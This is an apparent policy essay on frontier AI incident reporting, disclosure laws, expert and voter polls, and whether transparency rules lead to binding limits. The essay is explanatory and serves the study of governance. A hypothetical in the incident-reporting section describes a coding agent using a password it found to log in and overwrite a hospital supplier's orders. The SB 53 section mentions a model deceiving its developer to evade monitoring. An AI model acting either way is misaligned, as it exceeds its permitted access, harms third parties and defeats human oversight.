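# Agreement on AI Reporting and Oversight Measures, and Whether It Leads to Stronger Rules

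## The measures, and what is claimed for them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of them. Laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. Developers know much more than any government about what these models can do and what has gone wrong with them, and much of the early effort to govern AI has gone into narrowing that gap. To meet voluntary commitments or, increasingly, legal requirements, developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to an authority, or show a government new models before release.

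These measures concern information and mostly leave developers free to build and release what they like. They have supporters on most sides of the debate about AI, many of whom hope that modest measures will lead to binding limits, with outsiders checking that developers comply. Some critics expect the disclosures to accumulate without leading to stronger rules.

### Who tells what to whom

| Measure | Who informs whom | What they pass on | When |
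|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Developer to everyone | Which severe risks it tests for, what results would worry it, what it will then do | Standing document, with regular updates |
| Model report | Developer to everyone | One model's abilities, intended uses and test results | At release |
| Incident reporting | Usually developer to a designated authority | A harmful or dangerous event that meets set criteria | After the event, by a deadline |
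| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments to one another | Weaknesses, threats, worrying abilities | Continuously |
| Pre-deployment information sharing | Developer to a government | Test results, notice of a coming model, or access to it | Before release |
| Whistleblower protection | Employee to an authority or the company's board | Risks or misconduct inside the company | When the employee sees cause |
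| Third-party evaluation | Outside tester to developer, government or public | The tester's own findings | Before or after release |

Safety frameworks and model reports are transparency disclosures, meaning that anyone can read them. Writing a framework and publishing it are separate duties, however, and the published version is often redacted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the two duties separately among its common legal elements. The case for public disclosure over private filing is that outsiders often notice problems first. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, that journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms. They could also point to gaps in what developers disclose. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency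 Index, which scored 14 major developers on openness, gave them an average of 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for their efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

Some information is too sensitive to publish, so it matters who receives it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments, since rivals could exploit them. Safety test results, accounts of incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would have to contribute information to receive it from others. To make use of the reports, a government would need secure storage, staff who understand the material, the legal authority and resources to act, and enough independence to act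 impartially. Few governments had all of these when the paper was written, and it says they would have to build this capacity.

Most of these channels depend on developers describing themselves, but whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation can reveal things a developer did not choose to disclose. Whistleblower protection legally bans retaliation against people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing. Many existing protections cover breaches of the law, but a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that lawmakers consider covering good-faith reports of risk more broadly.

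Third-party evaluation means testing or auditing by a body outside the developer, though such bodies vary in how independent they are. A contractor has little independence if the developer pays it and can hold back its findings. Independent researchers don't have these ties, but terms of service often forbid the tests they want to run. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour for such work, meaning protection from penalty for people who report in good faith. Almost every reporting system that relies on volunteers includes this protection.

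### One event followed through three channels

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) most clearly distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing lets companies learn from one another about flaws before an incident occurs. Suppose a developer notices during testing that its new coding agent treats any password it finds in a file as permission to use it. The developer describes the flaw to other companies, and two of them find it in their own models. Such exchanges last only as long as the participants trust that candour will not lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a commercial advantage.

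In May, while working for a customer, the agent comes across a password for a hospital supplier's ordering system, logs in and overwrites a week of orders. The developer's engineers shut the agent down, cancel the passwords, warn the supplier and bring in forensic specialists. This is incident response, which aims to contain and repair the damage in real time.

Meanwhile the company's lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident and notify the designated state office within fifteen days, the ordinary limit under California's SB 53. Incident reporting runs one way, from company to authority, and a defined event triggers it. The authority now knows about the incident but may not be able to respond, and the Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates that capacity. A month later the developer writes up what it learned and shares it with other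 companies through the first channel.

If the password had expired and the login had failed, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. They describe a sequence that begins with a hazard (the agent's habit with passwords), moves to a situation that exposes the hazard to the outside world, and ends in a near miss or actual harm. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad legal reporting requirements bury the serious reports and make companies wary of talking.

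In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and under 1% had caused major harm. If AI incidents are at all similar, an authority that receives reports only of harm misses most of the evidence. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file reports, which is a reason for some caution about its preference for narrow triggers. But the worry about the volume of reports is fair, and Wei and Heim share it. They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

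They also found that a single reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability. Accountability needs an authority that can punish people, but an engineer who expects a fine won't volunteer the mistakes that learning depends on. Older industries have therefore tended to run separate systems, some voluntary and protected, others compulsory.

### Soft and hard agreements

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are too coarse for comparing these arrangements. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measure an agreement by three properties:

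- **Obligation**: the parties are legally bound, so that a breach opens them to legal claims and remedies as well as reproach.
- **Precision**: the rules state unambiguously what conduct they require, permit or forbid.
- **Delegation**: a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rules and to settle disputes.

How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it gives an outside body can each vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. Even binding agreements can leave the parties considerable freedom. Most arms control agreements let a party leave if it judges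 for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

A hard agreement is legally binding, precise and backed by a body that can check or enforce it. A soft agreement is voluntary, vague or without an enforcer. Suppose several companies pledge to test their models for severe risks before release. The pledge is not legally binding, each company decides what counts as a test, and nobody has the power to check or enforce it. Better drafting would make the pledge more precise, but it would still be voluntary and have no enforcer.

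A reporting statute sits much further along the scale. The duty is legal, the deadline and the recipient are exact (the definition of an incident is usually less so), a prosecutor can seek penalties, and courts can interpret the terms. An inspected limit might be a law that forbids the release of any model above a set level of skill at designing pathogens until government inspectors have run their own tests. It also scores high on all three properties, so the two measures sit close together on the scale.

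Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave strictness out of their scale, since a declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty. As a result, "hardening" can refer to two different changes. In the first, a promise to disclose becomes a legal duty to disclose, as has already happened to some voluntary commitments under SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. In the second, a duty to disclose becomes a limit on what a developer may do, combined with verification, which means that someone other than the reporting party checks that a report is true and complete. An authority that only enforces filing deadlines may never learn whether the filings are accurate. It is harder to tell whether the first change tends to lead to the second. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether agreements tend to harden over time, and they note that some have become softer.

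### Three meanings of agreement

The statement that everyone agrees on reporting can mean at least three things.

Agreement can mean that people say they favour a measure. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two camps wrote down what they agree on. One expects AI to remake the world, perhaps within a decade, while the other expects it to spread gradually, more as electricity did. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. This is real agreement between informed opponents, but the signatories gave up nothing to reach it, and agreeing on "auditing" doesn't settle who audits, with what access, or what follows from a bad result.

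Agreement can mean that parties sign the same text. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about model vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Signing fixes the wording and gives critics something to quote, but it may not change what the signatories do.

Agreement can also mean that parties accept a burden to comply, such as publishing an embarrassing test result, holding back a product, or letting in an inspector whose report they cannot edit. Compliance by itself is poor evidence of this, because a rule may require only what a company was doing anyway. Much of SB 53 codifies practices that the large developers already claimed to follow, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and Anthropic made much the same point when it endorsed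 the bill. Such a law can still be worth having, since it stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice and binds competitors who never adopted it. But compliance with it does not show how much the companies would accept if the rule became burdensome. A company may also accept a burden without approving of the rule, as when it lobbied against the rule but obeys it for fear of the penalty.

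### The claim in steps

Some prominent advocates favor requiring disclosure first and setting limits later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that making rules too early may entrench bad policy, while making them too late leaves people exposed. It argues that disclosure laws ease this dilemma by producing evidence while lawmakers wait and by building up a body of people who know how to check it. The paper calls California's law "a critical first step that will inform the policies that follow".

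Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a progression from disclosure laws to stronger rules that has already reached its second stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls concluding in 2023 and 2024 that nobody yet knew enough to write good binding rules. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the evidence from them to shape more targeted legislation. Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, proposing evaluators embedded inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. These proposals would burden Amodei's own company, but they might burden its competitors more.

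Both accounts are mainly about quality, in that better evidence should lead to better-designed rules. The political claim is stronger. It holds that modest measures make binding limits more likely, and it needs every link in a chain:

1. People and governments who otherwise disagree accept a measure.
2. Legislatures, companies or states adopt it without removing the parts that matter.
3. Once in force, it yields reliable information and institutions able to use it.
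4. That information and those institutions make binding limits with verification easier to agree.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys and joint statements are evidence only for the first. The second requires the text of a law or accord, preferably compared with earlier drafts, since a bill can lose its audit requirements before it is signed. The third requires records of what companies filed, what the authority did with those filings, and, most importantly, whether incidents discovered in other ways had also been reported through the official channel.

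There is little evidence from AI itself on the fourth link so far. Stanton (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled, though a Democratic Congress could change that from January. The evidence has to come mostly from theory, including the economics of monitoring, and from older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and arms control. In those fields, the successes are better known than the arrangements that exchanged information for decades without leading to stronger rules, so a fair test has to include both. A limit that followed disclosure may also have had another cause, such as an accident or a cheap substitute. For example, Amodei's case for moving to binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* rests mainly on what a single Anthropic model, Claude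 Mythos Preview, revealed about the risk of cyberattacks, and he does not cite any report filed under the disclosure laws.

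## What experts, the public and opposed camps say they support

Surveys, and texts that opponents write together, can show whether people who disagree about AI would accept the same measures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and unusually specific survey from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The survey invited 92 specialists to say what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one people replied (55.4%), and about half of them worked at such labs. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

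They rated 50 practices on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On average, 85% agreed with each practice and under 5% disagreed. Every practice had majority agreement except notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model. The results for the practices closest to today's reporting and oversight measures are as follows.

| What labs should do | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed |
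|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits of models before deployment | 98% | 84% | 2% |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 96% | 76% | 2% |
| Publish the results of outside scrutiny | 89% | 50% | 3% |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments | 86% | 54% | 3% |
| Register large training runs with a government | 78% | 37% | 10% |
| Notify a government before deployment | 73% | 25% | 10% |
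| Notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 11% | 13% |

Respondents could skip the questions about publishing results and about notifying other labs, and 37 or 38 of them answered each.

Nearly everyone thought a lab should report an accident to governments and other labs. Far fewer felt strongly that it should tell either of them about a model before releasing it. Lab employees gave the least support to notifying governments, averaging 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people in civil society. They also gave less support than others to pausing development when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. The sample was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. Across the whole list of measures, though, lab employees agreed more than the other groups did. They were also more supportive of letting researchers from rival labs examine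 a model before release, which makes the pattern hard to explain by self-interest alone.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Their statement about notifying governments doesn't specify which body a lab should tell or how long before release. The statements about publishing results exempt anything that would reveal too much proprietary information or itself create a significant risk. An employee who thinks a one-page summary is enough and an academic who wants the underlying data could both have chosen "strongly agree".

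Selection is a bigger problem for using the survey as proof of broad consensus. The researchers chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, acknowledged that they probably favoured people they already knew, and could not control who replied. People who dismiss AGI as hype were unlikely to be chosen. The survey is good evidence that one professional community, including its members inside the companies, agreed on a list of practices in 2023, but it doesn't show that the community's critics would have supported the same practices.

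*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger expert study, but it ranked risks and did not ask experts to choose among remedies, so it doesn't fill the gap. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged the severity of 24 risks, who was vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. They broadly agreed that the most responsibility lay with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They also rated a future with "pragmatic mitigations", and even then put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for five of the risks, including dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Because they rated the mitigations as a single package,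 their answers don't show how much reporting or auditing might contribute.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Support varied by policy, with 72% favouring rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but only 52% favouring audits for bias in the AI systems that employers use for hiring. About half (52%) said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs.

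### What American voters say about particular measures

Pollsters now ask the public about actual bills. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. The institute favours stronger rules, but it published its questions in full in *AI Toplines* (2026). When asking about a single proposal, it gave respondents an argument from supporters and another from critics before they answered.

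| Measure | Support | Oppose | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Independents in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress | 69% | 14% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| A permanent legal basis for CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models | 64% | 17% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
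| Testing by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% | 60% |

Support among Democrats and Republicans differs by no more than three points on each of the first four measures. Somewhat more voters supported a law requiring companies to test their models than supported testing by government experts, though clear majorities supported both. When the institute asked voters to choose between mandatory government review and a voluntary scheme, 65% chose mandatory review and 22% chose the voluntary scheme. Among voters under 35, only half chose mandatory review.

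Republican support looks even stronger in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. 85% supported independent audits of advanced AI companies, and 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, while 17% would leave testing to the companies. However, the wording encouraged support. Several questions mention President Trump's plans, and two call the developers "Big Tech". On a question about how the government should approach risky AI systems, respondents could choose a drug-style review, government approval before release, or "neither". The 9% who chose "neither" had no other way to express a preference for lighter rules.

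Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports the highest support for publication and outside review. Of 1,690 adults who answered in June 2026, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. A binding limit was almost as popular as disclosure, which counts against the idea that disclosure is the most the public will accept. Strong support was 55% for disclosure and 45% for the power to block.

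Nearly all the experts of 2023 endorsed incident reporting, but it comes up less often in these polls. *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (GBH, 2026) describes a Massachusetts poll that did include it. The poll covered nine measures, including a duty to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protection for employees who report problems, yearly updates to safety plans and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Average support across the nine was 56%, and it was lower among Republicans. The average doesn't show support for the reporting duty alone, but it is far below the national figures for testing and disclosure, even though Massachusetts leans heavily Democratic. Support for general safety measures may therefore not carry over to a detailed bill.

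All these polls are of Americans, so they don't show whether voters in Europe or China want the same things. Judging whether governments agree requires a different kind of evidence.

### What happens when the question includes a cost

The wording of a question can shift support as much as the choice of measure does. In 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76% answered yes and 12% no (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The question included no cost or standard of proof, so people without a prior view had little apparent reason to answer no.

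In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements presented without a counterargument, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support ranged from 55% to 71% for proposals presented with arguments on both sides. These were different proposals, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of hearing an argument. Still, Verasight's higher figures eight days later fit the same pattern, since its question about disclosure included no objection. Its published answers also have no "not sure" category, which 15% to 20% of the institute's respondents chose on single proposals.

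Several polls asked about the same bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of advanced models and created liability for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found that 59% of voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it, while 74% supported the general idea of requiring safety measures for advanced models. The *California Likely Voter Survey* found 77% of likely voters in favour after describing the proposal to them. The institute's later poll, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, asked about parts of the bill separately and found at least 80% support for each of safety measures, cybersecurity, emergency shutdown and liability.

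All of these figures show a majority, but they range from 59% to 83%, and a campaigner could truthfully quote any of them. In the last poll, just 16% of voters agreed with the bill's opponents. Agreeing meant accepting both that the bill would harm innovation in California and that its supporters were fear-mongering, and many people might believe the first claim without the second.

A survey tests support better when it presents the objections in their strongest form. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against testing and audits convincing, for example that so much caution would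 hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At the end, 79% wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, 78% wanted government audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government on request how they had trained a program. Republicans and Democrats were within four points of each other on all three, and the overall figures had barely changed since a similar survey in 2024.

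This is the strongest evidence here that support persists through debate. But it concerns programs that make decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking and hiring, where the harms are familiar and a regulator often already exists. Support for testing these programs may not carry over to frontier models, whose worst risks are more speculative.

A few polls about AI in general mention slower progress as a trade-off. Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults in September 2026, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if development slowed. About 81% put safety ahead of innovation, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead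 of China, and the poll did not establish which they would choose if they had to. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll in which voters did have to choose. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to keep ahead of countries like China.

So the support doesn't disappear when a question mentions slower AI development as a drawback. But slower development takes nothing from most respondents this year, and none of these questions about reporting or testing mentions higher prices or the loss of a service they use. A legislator could reasonably conclude from the polls that few voters would object to a reporting law, but questions about approval can't show whether many would vote against a legislator who opposed one.

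### Less agreement about who should be in charge

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences negligible, and they mostly are on its own specific questions. They are larger when a question involves the current government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans. The survey used a panel built by random sampling, which usually represents the public better than panels people choose to join.

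The Annenberg question was about the government's record, which in 2026 was that of a Republican administration, so party loyalty probably accounts for some of the 22-point gap. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports the reverse order on whether to regulate AI, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour.

Trust in the government as a regulator has shifted between the parties in the same way. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that 67% of adults in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. That share had risen among Democrats from 54% in 2024 to 74%, and fallen among Republicans from 70% to 61%. The change of president presumably explains much of this change. Confidence in companies was little higher, with 59% of adults doubting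 that they would develop and use AI responsibly. With so little confidence in the government, many people who want it to be able to stop a dangerous model must also doubt that it would use that power well.

That matters for any measure that gives a government sensitive information. A voter may like the idea of a federal testing office but dislike the officials who run it this year, and a new administration can reverse that feeling even if the law stays the same. Independent testing avoids some of this difficulty, which may help explain why it polls so well. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found majorities for government regulation, for companies working together on shared rules, and for testing by independent experts. People were evidently willing to support all three at once, so these majorities do not settle which body should have final authority. The Annenberg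 panel's answers in February and March did not settle the question either. About 52% wanted the federal government to lead on AI regulation, 15% preferred the states, and a third weren't sure.

The parties differ most clearly on cooperation with other countries. Just under half of Republicans support shared standards, as the last row of the table above shows. In a May 2026 Fox News poll that offered a choice between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Americans' agreement on testing is a poor guide to how they would respond to a treaty that requires it.

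### Texts that opponents wrote together

Unlike a poll, a joint text requires its writers to agree on the wording. The best example is the November 2025 essay in Asterisk. It brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from *AI 2027*, which forecasts rapid change, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that change will be gradual. Several of the group had met at a workshop in July 2025, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied.

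Besides the audits and whistleblower protections that both sides support, point 8 of the essay calls for safe harbours for independent researchers and detailed reports on why developers believe their systems are safe. Only one item in the point is plainly a legal duty: developers "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures. Point 8 says the rest "should" be done, but not who would compel a developer that refused. Point 9 asks governments to build the expertise to follow the industry, help evaluate models (especially where national security is at stake), and coordinate defences that companies can't put in place alone.

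Point 11 goes considerably further than publishing a safety framework and a report on each released model. The two camps disagree about whether capability would explode if AI systems automated AI research, or whether obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data would hold progress back. But both think that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, so they want the public to learn quickly about the latest capability trends, the rules companies try to instil in their models, the techniques for controlling those models, and related safety incidents and test results. That would cover work inside a company well before any product launch.

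Both sides also agree, in point 7 of the essay, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. Their agreement therefore extends beyond sharing information, though the essay contains no proposal for inspecting or enforcing this limit. The same disclosures could also lead them to disagree later. If a company reported that its models now did most of its research, one camp might see a reason for an emergency halt, while the other might wait to see whether anything changed outside the company.

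In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on broad aims rather than particular measures. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: an arrangement for living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security order stable enough for rival powers to build that arrangement. Hardly anyone would reject either aim, and a shared aim might give rivals a reason to begin talking. But a supporter of strict licensing and an opponent of all new rules could both endorse these aims, each believing that the other's policy would make them impossible to achieve. The essay in Asterisk is better evidence of agreement on measures, because the people who wrote it had publicly argued against each other and then had to agree on particular proposals.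 But there were only six of them, and all had chosen to take part.

### What companies ask legislators for

Companies have more at stake than poll respondents or essayists, because they would have to comply. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law for the largest developers. Each developer would write and publish its own framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify its own compliance, and publish a summary of the tests on each model it deployed. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending.

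In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that included dropping a proposed state office for frontier models. The company wanted less outside authority than the bill's sponsors did. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would give the government far more authority. A company's position can evidently change a lot in two years, and it won't necessarily move toward stricter rules.

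In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear of AI to achieve regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for a wave of state legislation that he thought was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

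The exemption addresses the complaint about small companies well, but it does less to address the concern about large competitors, since a law that requires what Anthropic already does will cost Anthropic less than a rival starting from nothing. Amodei's later outline is better evidence that Anthropic would accept a real burden, though asking for a government power to block risky training is easier than complying when the government uses it.

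Most voters and some of the industry support independent testing of AI models, but they disagree about whether it should be mandatory. In late September 2026, Claims Journal reports, technology executives agreed with President Trump on voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. These included third-party assessments of their models and tighter internal controls. Most voters also say they want outside assessment, but in the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by almost three to one.

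The meaning of "transparency" varies even more. In the Maryland survey, it meant telling the government, on request, how a company had trained a program that makes decisions about people. In Verasight's survey, it meant publishing the results of safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 proposal asked for a plan that the company writes itself and a summary of tests on deployed models, while the joint essay calls for companies to promptly tell the public about internal capability trends and safety incidents. A developer could fully comply with Anthropic's proposal without disclosing a model that it uses only internally, which is the case that *AI 2027* treats as most worrying.

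## What legislatures kept and what they dropped

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three American states passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress drafted several more. Earlier drafts of many of these laws are public, and comparing them with the final texts shows how much of the proposed oversight became law.

CSIS compared nine texts, six of them state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois SB 315, and bills from Michigan and Massachusetts that have not passed. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. All nine would have a developer adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all would also have the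 developer protect its models from theft. Incident reporting, which almost every expert in the 2023 survey endorsed, appears in most of the legislation, but Michigan's bill would let each developer decide whether and how to report.

The table compares the three state laws with EU law. The EU column combines the AI Act, which is binding but states its duties for frontier developers broadly, with the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes in detail how a company can meet those duties.

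| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers whose models took over 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers whose models took over 10²⁵ operations to train, or whose models the EU designates |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
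| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Optional; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | Optional; developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | Yearly, from January 2028 | Outside evaluation of models under the Code, with exceptions |
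| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None in the act itself | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Yes, under the EU's general whistleblowing directive |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois set much shorter reporting deadlines than California, but all three states require reports on only a narrow set of events. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or the loss of control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1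 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers don't have to report most near misses, because only one clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code allows two days for reporting disrupted infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. EU officials may therefore learn of a death later than Illinois officials would, but they should learn of many events that Illinois officials would not.

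EU law also covers more models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American computing threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the European one. The count of three probably understates how many models the state laws cover, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

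### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both of California's bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model and its derivatives down completely | No such duty |
| Risky releases | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer describes how it weighs risk before release |
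| Outside audit | Required | Optional |
| Computing providers | Must check who their customers are | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | Over $1 billion |

The shutdown duty was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Legislators negotiating the EU AI Act never seriously considered anything like it, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included it.

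In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 doesn't address that objection, because it still covers only models above a very high computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general propose new legislation if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but the final law omits this provision. Industry opposition to SB 1047 explains SB 53's design better than the veto message does.

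After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California Report, in which Bommasani and colleagues supported disclosure, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation of models. They also warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing tobacco companies that had distorted public understanding despite the evidence, and called for independent checks on companies' claims. In July 2025, the month after the report came out, Wiener proposed adding disclosure duties to SB 53, then a smaller bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The July version also required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the version that reached Newsom in September did not.

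The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, but called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law follows the report closely on disclosure but much less closely on verification.

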